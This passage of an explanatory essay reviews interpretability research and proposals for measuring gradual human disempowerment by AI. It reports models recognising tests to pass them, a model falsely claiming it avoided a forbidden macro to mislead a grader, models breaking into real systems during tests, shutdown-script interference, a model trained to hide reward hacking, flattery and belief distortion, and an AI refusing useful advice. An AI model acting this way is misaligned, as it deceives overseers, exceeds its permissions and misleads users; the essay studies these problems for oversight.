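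The decline matters most when a model conceals what it is doing. If a model that handles benefits claims openly wrote that it had worded a letter to discourage an appeal, the problem would again be finding a manager who objected to it.

### Amodei's case for looking inside

Even if written reasoning fails, examining a model's internals may not succeed either. Amodei makes the best-known case that it can in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay. He describes modern AI as something developers grow more than build. They choose the conditions, much as a gardener chooses the soil and the trellis, but can't predict or easily explain the structure that results.

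Amodei's main argument against relying on behaviour is about deception. Testers already look for deceit by interacting with a model, but he compares this to asking somebody whether they are a terrorist. The answers may be useful, but they are obviously unreliable. He wants something like an MRI scan that would detect tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as flaws in a model's defences. Developers could scan a model, treat the problem with further training and then scan it again, as a doctor would.

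He also makes a brief argument about institutions. Because nobody can catch a model having deceitful thoughts, people are left with abstract arguments that some find convincing and others find laughable. This makes it hard to win support for addressing the risk. Better evidence from inside models could therefore help people both notice the risk and act on it. But such evidence would exist only where a model was at fault.

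Amodei does not include gradual disempowerment in his list of dangers. He comes closest when he writes that AI systems will be central to the economy, technology and national security, and so autonomous that total ignorance of how they work would be unacceptable. This is a reason to understand AI systems, but a society could understand them very well and still hand its institutions over to them.

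Amodei's own figures show how far the research had to go. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, the researchers had found about 3% of them at most. He still bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. He says openly that Anthropic, his company, hopes to gain a commercial advantage by explaining its models' decisions. But he thought it was too early to require diagnostic scans of models by law, because it wasn't clear what the law should require of companies.

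### Potts's answers to sceptics

Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, defends the field with fewer promises about safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a discussion paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, answers several common objections.

Potts argues that neural networks aren't too complicated to understand, because people designed and built them and each one is a closed system in which every step follows from the last. Biologists face a harder task and aren't discouraged. This is a fair reason to try, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave a lot out. Biologists, for example, understand a great deal about cells but can't predict everything a cell will do.

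Other sceptics think AI is a branch of engineering that can progress by trial and error. For Potts, this is like saying that structural engineers don't need models of the wind. He also rejects the complaint that interpretability never improves anything. For example, he says the discovery of induction heads led to better model designs, a result that Segerie counted as a drawback.

Potts calls the safety objection the hardest to answer, and largely concedes it. He thinks interpretability can make AI safer in the long run, but as of August 2025 he had no success story to offer. He gives the example of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to examine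 the model's internals.

The example is particularly relevant to slow risk because Davidson's best case for lasting mild misalignment was that customers might prefer AI that flatters them. Overseers caught and corrected this flattering model without looking inside it, but they may have been lucky that the flattery was so extreme. A model that became slightly more agreeable every month would be harder to catch by watching its behaviour.

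Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would put most of his trust in large, diverse teams of people and AI systems that try to expose its weaknesses. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability to prepare for when such tests begin to fail, as he expects they inevitably will when the stakes rise.

Sengupta and colleagues claim more, but they list many of the same limits. Tracing a model's computation takes a lot of skilled labour and was not yet practical for models with hundreds of billions of weights. Like Segerie, they worry that researchers may settle on a convincing story that isn't true. In one study they describe, a model based its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race, but a popular explanation tool could be made to attribute them to a harmless one. An auditor who trusted the tool would have passed a discriminatory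 model. The paper comes from a company laboratory and describes favourably an explanation method that Sankarapu helped develop.

Models' internals could also become harder to read. UK AISI counts human-readable internal representations among the properties of today's systems that may not last, and judged in May 2026 that newer methods were not mature enough to make up for the expected losses. Some future models might do all their reasoning in internal states and write none of it down. Overseers would then need interpretability more than ever, but it might still not work.

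### Whether understanding has to come first

The claim about timing, which is separate from the claim about necessity, is that research on model internals might take so long that it has to start well before anybody needs the results. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the models' growing intelligence. He expected systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

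These dates are a good reason to hurry, but they don't justify delaying other oversight. Five to ten years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035. If very powerful AI arrives sooner, institutions will have to oversee it for several years with whatever other tools they have. Potts's plan also puts interpretability later, since he would rely on behavioural tests first and turn to models' internals once those tests stopped working.

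Research on institutions can have long lead times as well. To find out whether automation has changed how the benefits office treats people, researchers must know how it treated them before. In year one, they could record how often caseworkers made exceptions, how many refused claimants appealed and what happened to those who didn't. By year ten, the caseworkers would have left and much of this information would be impossible to recover, however good the tools for reading models had become.

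Interpretability has to come first only where work on institutions depends on its results. Some of that work may, such as writing rules about what a model inspection should include. But an auditor can already check who is allowed to change the model, whether the office keeps proper records of its decisions, and whether anybody can switch the model off. Researchers can do both kinds of work at the same time, so timing is a reason to start both early.

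### AI advisers that would warn people

Another argument also begins with models but relies much less on regulators and auditors. If people had AI advisers they could trust, the advisers would warn them that they were losing influence, and people could respond while they still had some.

In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (May 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research imagines that everybody has an AI representative that is aligned with them and can compete with the AI that others use. It would tell shareholders when they were about to lose control of their company, and voters when their government would soon stop answering to them. It could invest a person's savings as skilfully as anybody else's, and would point out when people were making a mistake by their own standards, unless they asked it not to. Greenblatt thinks this would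 resolve most of the problem if it happened early enough, though he isn't sure that good advisers would arrive before people had lost much of their influence.

He said the post took him about an hour and a half, and he doubts the threat itself. Like Davidson, he thinks a small group of people gaining too much power is more likely than everybody losing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that if everybody were losing power, they would all have an extremely strong incentive to stop it.

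The argument requires trustworthy advisers, however developers achieve that. Interpretability could help people check for hidden loyalties, as it might for secret restrictions on the claimants' assistants. A user would have trouble noticing that an adviser never mentioned the options its manufacturer disliked, because people seek advice about things they don't already know. On this view, inspecting models would protect people's ability to respond to slow risk, even though it wouldn't reveal the risk directly.

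### Kulveit's objections

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied within days in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025). He accepts that such advisers would help somewhat, and the original paper had recommended something similar. But he points out that companies and governments will also have AI representatives, and will be able to pay for better ones.

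To illustrate, he imagines that individuals currently have 60% of the influence in the world, companies 20% and states 20%. To extend his example, if personal AI doubled what each individual can do, while more expensive AI quadrupled what companies and states can do, the ratio would become 120 to 80 to 80. Individuals' share would fall from 60% to about 43%, even though each of them could do more than before.

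Rich organisations can already hire better lawyers than most people can, but Kulveit thinks AI would change more than the size of that gap. At present, companies rely on human thinking, so a person who sues one may outsmart the people working for it. Someone relying on a cheap AI model would be much less likely to outsmart a company using an advanced one with far more computing power. Companies also lose information and time because their thinking is spread over many employees. AI systems could remove that handicap by sharing information and strategy smoothly, while the representatives of millions of people with different aims might struggle to cooperate. Kulveit concludes that people would also need something like a state that is committed to empowering its citizens.

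Readers of the two posts disagreed about how serious this is. One thought that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. Another proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative and have the representatives debate in a kind of giant parliament. A critic of Greenblatt's post had already warned that a government that supplied the advisers could insist that they put its laws first, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the laws. Someone else replied that those in power are not a single group, and that some would defend the system against the others.

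Kulveit has also asked who would seek the advice. Defenders of the argument answer that self-interest is enough, because directors and ministers want to keep their positions and would ask whether a new arrangement threatened them. That seems right for people who have power to lose, but it is less reassuring for the disability claimants, whose representative might correctly tell them that they were losing influence. The same critic of Greenblatt's post wondered what a representative could do for a worker completely outclassed by robots, who would have nothing left to bargain with.

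Even people who ask an AI about these risks may not be able to use its answer. In Kulveit's example, an honest and law-abiding AI tells its user that society is gradually disempowering people and that only a massive reform of government would help. It then says it can't give advice on destabilising the government and offers tips on mental health instead.

Both outcomes have precedents. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. By contrast, chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them. Both warnings were sound, but replacing a few chemicals was far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels. Giving up AI that does most of the economy's work would probably be more like replacing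 fossil fuels, so a warning would be most useful before the economy came to depend on AI.

Greenblatt and Kulveit also disagree about what to study now. Greenblatt gives low priority to research on how a whole civilisation could stay aligned with people's interests, because it looks hard and trustworthy AI advisers could do it later. Kulveit's research group, ACS, tried to start part of this research by having AI systems of different strengths negotiate with one another. Such experiments need a lot of engineering and computing power, and Kulveit reports that the group cut them back to almost nothing for lack of funding. He was asking for support when he wrote this, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But the experiments could have helped show how much worse a person with a cheap adviser does against a company with an expensive one, which is a large part of his disagreement with Greenblatt.

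## What interpretability has given overseers so far

In August 2025, Potts had no example to offer of interpretability making AI safer. Within two months, Anthropic published a possible one, in which its researchers used a model's internals to correct a safety test that the model had recognised as a test. The company has since used similar tools to trace odd behaviour to faulty training data and to investigate models that broke into real computer systems.

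The value of each result for oversight depends on what it let people outside the research team know or decide. Those people could be managers who approve releases, independent testers, regulators or members of the public, but so far most have worked at the company that built the model.

### A perfect score that hid a problem

Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the autumn of 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, which put a model in invented situations where it could do harm. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

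The researchers responded with steering, much as in the mouse and cheese experiment. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how they took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt about being in a test and those for a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations and reran the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

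The people deciding on the release could therefore no longer take the 0% at face value. They already had some reason to doubt it, because Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, had said it couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). Steering gave them a rough estimate of that effect. Outsiders could read about the work in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, but they couldn't repeat it, because steering requires access to the model's internals.

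Testers design these situations to tempt the model, so the 8% doesn't predict how often it would misbehave in ordinary use. The figure may also be too low, because steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, or too high, because changing the activations may have disturbed something else. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour increased in only some cases.

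Nanda concludes that the field's attempts at near-complete understanding contributed nothing here. That seems right about complete explanations, but less so about the tools researchers built while pursuing them. Transformer describes features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" that grew stronger during training. These features activated when the model read emails meant to trick it into blackmail, which helped explain why the old tests had stopped working.

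Anthropic reports that the internals of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, still appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### Turning activations into text

To steer a model, researchers must already know which property they want to change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool for cases where researchers don't know this. The tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), turns an activation into a few short passages of English.

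Nobody has a list of correct descriptions to train such a tool on, so the researchers used two modified copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation *h*. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*. The researchers measure success as

1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation and E means the average over many examples. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

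During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA helped researchers work out why early versions sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They began to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They later found such examples, which gave the people who prepare training data a specific problem to look for.

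In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could have been a small deception. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, not in the text before it. The researchers concluded that the model had already worked out the answer and noticed the discrepancy, but had not planned to deceive. A separate method that traces how features influence an answer also indicated that the model relied on its own earlier calculation.

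The tool also found something more worrying in Claude Mythos Preview. A training task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts in computer code. The model used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it hadn't. The NLA described the line as a way to mislead the grader, while the model's written output contained no such reasoning. Anyone reading the program could have caught the false statement, but the NLA gave evidence about why the model wrote it.

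### Measuring suspicions that a model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random points from each response and counted the model as aware if the description of any point referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in real conversations.

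These percentages depend heavily on the number of points. If the tool wrongly mentioned a test in one description out of 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. With one error in 100, it would be about 39%. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 points often missed the few sentences where it did so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

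Comparisons can still help a testing team choose between two versions of a test before relying on the results. When the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every one, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### An auditing game with a known answer

Real audits rarely reveal whether the auditor missed something. Marks and colleagues therefore trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden goal, then asked blinded teams to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to an AI auditor.

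The model had learned from invented research documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models score such recipes higher. To win, the auditor had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in reward models, and listing its odd habits wasn't enough.

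With an NLA but no access to the training data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of winning, the chance of at least one win in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. But the graders in this game knew the right answer, and a real auditor would have to work out which of the ten reports was correct.

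The researchers also had help choosing which layer of the network to read, because earlier work had located the relevant information just before the model's midpoint. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Somebody investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The auditor also did well with a much simpler method, searching the documents from the model's first stage of training. It often searched for "reward model" and found the invented research almost immediately. When the auditor could search these documents, the NLA added nothing. An outside inspector might therefore gain more from the right to search a developer's training data than from a tool for reading activations. Searching wouldn't work for every fault. Anthropic points out that the responsible data may be extremely rare, or that the fault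 may not come from any particular data.

### How far auditors can trust the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain made-up claims. When Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was not in the text. Anyone can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details and claims repeated at several points in a text were more likely to be true.

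The descriptions may also sound like thoughts partly because of how the researchers prepared the tool. Before the main training, they trained it on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at each point. They acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the deeper objection that a text might identify an activation without explaining it, as a fingerprint can identify a person without describing what they are like. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar tool. The tool's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

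*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports further signs that NLAs can achieve good reconstruction without producing useful descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for 500 rounds. All their scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds, but some then fell even though the reconstructions kept improving. A final, additional training step made the descriptions considerably more accurate about the text.

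One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests closely resembles a question an auditor might ask. They gave Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square beside the correct answer in the first 30 and beside a wrong answer in the last. When Qwen got the last one wrong, they checked whether it would have given the same answer without the square. An AI judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the square had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the tool helped the judge much. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

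NLAs are also hard to apply to whole transcripts because they write about 500 tokens (fragments of text) for every activation they describe. Covering a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens for a person or another AI model to read. Auditors can sample a few points instead, but they may miss the important one, as happened with the blackmail test.

An auditor is also likely to receive a customised copy of a model, and training a new NLA for each copy would cost more than the audit. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether an existing NLA would still work on copies trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in the NLA's descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. This is encouraging because an auditor can read the descriptions at many positions, but one who didn't know there was a secret word would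 still have to notice it.

### Investigating the break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

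Anthropic's interpretability team invested significantly in these investigations, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Such cases often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation drove its decisions. If the model had no sign that the systems were real, the company mainly needs to fix its test environment, but if the model had such signs and carried on anyway, the company also needs to change the model.

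This may be the clearest case so far in which people outside the company could use the findings, because customers, regulators and owners of the affected systems all had reason to want an explanation. But Anthropic was investigating its own models after a mistake it had made, with access to internals that outsiders normally lack. A regulator who doubted Anthropic's reading of the activations would need the same access to check it.

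### When simpler methods do better

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It expected a probe built from a few understandable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, which can use any pattern in the activations. This proved mostly false. The team also got poor results when it used sparse autoencoders to remove unwanted knowledge from models.

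Nanda now thinks that sparse autoencoders are good for suggesting explanations nobody had considered, but work less well than ordinary probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. A company trying to catch requests for help with a weapon knows what it is looking for, so an ordinary probe would probably work better.

Single neurons, which sparse autoencoders were meant to improve on, have a similar record. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but help auditors find hidden behaviours. They also used neurons to examine public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing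 it. A regulator without interpretability tools could still use this finding by asking for stronger evidence whenever a company says its model has forgotten something dangerous.

DeepMind's team also investigated a case in which it did not need to examine the model's internals. In earlier experiments, some models had interfered with a script that would have shut them down before they finished their tasks, which looked like self-preservation. The team read a model's written reasoning and found that it was apparently trying to complete the tasks in its instructions. When the researchers changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Anybody with ordinary access to the model could have done the same, although reading its reasoning will become less reliable if models write less of it down.

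### Why two leading teams changed course

The DeepMind team drew on these experiences when it announced its change of direction in December 2025. Its useful results had all come from partial understanding, and near-complete explanations still seemed far off. Models had also become capable enough for researchers to study problems such as evaluation awareness directly.

The team now starts from a long-term goal and looks for a task it can use today to measure progress. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from recognising tests, researchers can try to suppress that recognition in current models. They may still follow their curiosity, but Nanda says they aim to stop after two weeks and look for an objective way to check whether they have found something true and useful.

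The team described several ways in which this work could help:

| Way of helping | Example |
|---|---|
| Explaining misbehaviour | Working out whether a model that put a security flaw in important code was scheming or confused |
| Supporting other safety research | Suppressing evaluation awareness, or finding out what a safety technique changed inside a model |
| Preventing extremely harmful actions | Using cheap probes to watch a model that may be misaligned while it works |
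| Improving training | Using internals to influence which of several possible solutions a model learns |

None of these is about institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Explaining misbehaviour comes closest, because the team wants evidence strong enough to persuade the people who would have to act on it, and notes that such evidence would also be valuable to those who want AI development to slow down. But the investigation starts with a model that has done something alarming. The list reflects the team's priorities, and the team said it would be excited to hear of other ways to help.

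It has also given up on proving that a model is safe, and hopes instead to gather enough evidence to establish what drove a particular bad action, which is much easier. This suits an accident investigation, but an institution deciding whether to hand over more of its work to a model usually wants to know that nothing will go wrong.

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey says that over the past year the team had moved from full reverse-engineering towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It mainly aims to catch misalignment that models don't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise from training, partly at other levels of abstraction.

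The change was partly a response to the incidents and to the decline of visible reasoning. Both are good reasons to want results soon, but the slow scenarios unfold over a longer period than this horizon covers. Eighteen months after the benefits office began to automate, its caseworkers would still be using AI only to summarise files and draft decisions.

### Whether useful work crowds out understanding

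Ngo had told Segerie that basic research shouldn't need a list of uses, and he objected to DeepMind's change on similar grounds. He thought expecting work to prove useful within ten years would steer researchers away from important discoveries. He saw the new approach as part of a wider retreat in AI safety towards small improvements, though he considered it more principled than much of the rest.

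Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could reduce the risk substantially even without a complete solution. One reader defended the DeepMind team by citing the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a scientific approach gains its standing by solving a few problems that researchers already consider urgent. Hendrycks called the outcome entirely foreseeable and said the 2021 agenda had left out interpretability because of doubts about mechanistic interpretability.

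DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders counts against Ngo's argument. For about six months, the team improved reconstruction scores without learning much about whether sparse autoencoders could do what it hoped. It learned far more once it tried to use them in practice. In later work on NLAs, reconstruction kept improving while some auditing scores fell, which is another reason to test usefulness directly.

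However, the teams may have given up on complete explanations just as these were becoming more realistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, the apparent mixing of many concepts in each unit. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and he works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Knowing what each neuron responds to would also fall far short of explaining how billions of them produce a decision.

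The stricter test of usefulness is poorly suited to slow risks because it favours dangers that researchers can reproduce in an experiment and measure within weeks. They can count how often a model attempts blackmail in a test, but they would struggle to find a two-week task that measures whether claimants have lost influence over a benefits office.

### What these tools could do for the benefits office

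The tools would be most useful if the office's model were hiding something. Comparing matched files fails if the model recognises the audit, but an examiner could first use steering to suppress that recognition, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. The office would need either a developer willing to run the test or an open model on which the office could run it.

If the model were only slightly misaligned, the tools might help trace the problem to its training, as they did with the replies in Russian. An NLA might also describe a letter as intimidating before anyone had complained about it. But an appeals judge would often want to know whether the model would have decided differently if one fact in the file had changed. NLAs have so far added nothing to an ordinary transcript on that kind of question, and the judge would do better to change the fact and run the case again.

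If a model obediently carried out harmful budget cuts, the tools could at most confirm that it was following its instructions. They would help even less when the harm comes from its interactions with the bank's and landlord's models. In all of these experiments, researchers examined one model at a time, and none followed a decision from one institution to the next.

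## What research aimed directly at slow, systemic risk looks like

Most of the proposed research on slow, systemic risk doesn't require looking inside an AI model, but researchers have finished little of it. Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring how much influence people have, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening the influence of people, and learning how a whole civilisation can stay aligned with the people in it. A few months later, co-author Raymond Douglas published a longer list, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025). Douglas thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours, and offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans people sent. Seven had arrived by the post's last update.

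The projects need very different things from AI companies:

| Line of work | Main question | What researchers need | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | How much influence do people still have? | Usage data, surveys and public records | Several proposed measures |
| Studies of AI users | Does AI distort what people believe and do? | Conversations, but no internals | One large study of Claude users |
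| History and forecasting | How have groups lost power before, and what might come next? | Archives, and language models trained on old text | A forecasting tool in development |
| Simulated societies | What happens when many AI agents interact? | The agents' behaviour | Early experiments |
| Agency in language models | How does a model that imitates people come to have goals? | Internals and behaviour | Mostly ideas, with few rigorous experiments |
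| Civilisation-scale alignment | How can people and institutions keep each other in check? | Neither internals nor usage data | A research question |
| Limits on AI | Which decisions and assets should stay with people? | Mostly neither | Policy proposals |
| Tools that complement people | How can people and AI work better together? | The behaviour of people and AI as teams | Products, but a shortage of good tests |
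| Retraining by outsiders | Who gets to align a model? | Access to the model's weights | A policy proposal |

### Measuring how much influence people have

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for each part of society they worry about. In the economy, statisticians could count AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and track how many major company decisions AI makes. In culture, they could measure how much popular content comes from AI. In politics, they could track how complicated laws have become, because people struggle to control laws they can't understand.

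Some of these figures could rise without anybody losing influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, points out that if AI wrote everyone's code, many people would be glad of the help. The same objection applies to *Tracking AI Influence*, a personal website that gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. AI's share of decisions at the benefits office would climb towards 100% whether or not claimants could still get a bad rule changed.

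The post suggests adding interviews with the people affected, or testing whether they can predict what a system will do. It also considers formal measures of power, which roughly capture how well someone could pursue many different goals from their current position. These measures can also mislead, because someone who has the means to achieve many goals isn't very powerful if they don't know how to use them.

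*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, which combines four scores for each country or other jurisdiction:

index = *wₚπₚ* + *wₛπₛ* + *wᵣπᵣ* + *w_dπ_d*

Here *πₚ* is the share of widely consumed works created mainly by people, and *πₛ* is the share of distribution and promotion decisions made by people. *πᵣ* reflects how much people interact with one another rather than with AI, and *π_d* compares the diversity of AI-made and AI-selected culture with that of human culture. Each jurisdiction sets its own weights *w*, which add up to 1.

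Suppose a country gives all four scores a weight of 0.25, and they stand at 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. The index is 0.7. If AI then takes over every decision about what people see, *πₛ* drops from 0.4 to zero, but the index falls only to 0.6. The government could hide that drop by cutting the weight on *πₛ* to 0.1 and raising the others to 0.3, which would put the index at 0.72, above the original 0.7. Douglas warns that governments may have reasons to reduce human influence, so somebody else should probably set the weights.

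A more general measure has been slow to appear. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in August 2025, Duvenaud described an effort to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index. It involved Deger Turan, another co-author of the original paper, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus. A Metaculus index combines forecasts on many questions into one score from −100 to 100. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2030 and threats to American democracy, but none on disempowerment. The democracy index might reflect some loss of political influence, but it wouldn't show whether AI or a would-be autocrat had caused it.

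Duvenaud explained that such an index is hard to build because its makers have to define what it means for a group to want something, and then estimate what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. A law that most people like may have passed because voters have influence, or only because the government happened to agree with them.

### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux's (2026) report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, is titled *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. It avoids part of this difficulty by looking at who is able to decide. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to look for decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a question if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would take away that ability.

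Suppose three officials at the benefits office decide appeals by majority vote. Any two of them can settle a case, so there are three minimal coalitions, all of them human. If an AI model replaces one official, only one of the three coalitions is still entirely human. If a second model replaces another official, no minimal coalition is entirely human, and the two models can settle every case without the remaining official. The minimal coalitions still have two members each, so tracking size alone would miss the change. Moon and Boudreaux also propose tracking who belongs to the minimal coalitions and how the decisive coalitions are distributed.

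They describe three ways AI can reduce human agency: people lose their places in a decision, AI systems gain places, or AI chooses which options reach the people deciding. The third is the hardest to detect by looking at who sits on a panel. For example, three human officials could have every vote on appeals while a model decided which appeals they saw.

In the formal end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a human dictator or an AI system, so the measure can't distinguish gradual disempowerment from ordinary tyranny without information about who is in the coalition.

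Formal votes can also overstate people's influence. The benefits office's 20 remaining officials could belong to every decisive coalition and still approve whatever the models recommend. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes testing for this rubber-stamping by sending officials decisions they ought to reject and counting how many they approve. If they approved 45 out of 50 obviously wrong refusals, they would be a weak check on the models. But a commenter on the post noted that testers will mostly plant the mistakes they expect. The test could also miss cases where officials spot a real mistake but do nothing because they fear liability.

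Running the test or counting the coalitions requires the office's cooperation, or a law that compels it, but not access to a model's internals. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and the military, and regular checks on whether an organisation could return decisions to people. Their summary recommendations include no thresholds, and they say there is no widely accepted way to track the loss of human decision-making.

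### What people let Claude decide

The most substantial results so far come from *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. AI models read and summarised the conversations, so the researchers could look for patterns without reading private chats.

They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are wrong, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. For instance, someone who wants to save a forest but is too busy to write to the planning authority might ask an AI assistant to do it. If the letter misrepresents their position, they have acted against their values even though their views haven't changed.

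A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common serious problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. Claude typically validated what users already thought. In some conversations, it told people that coincidences and technical glitches proved a conspiracy against them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs at this rate.

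Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The researchers also found signs of actual harm, such as users who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. Users' beliefs had become distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and their actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

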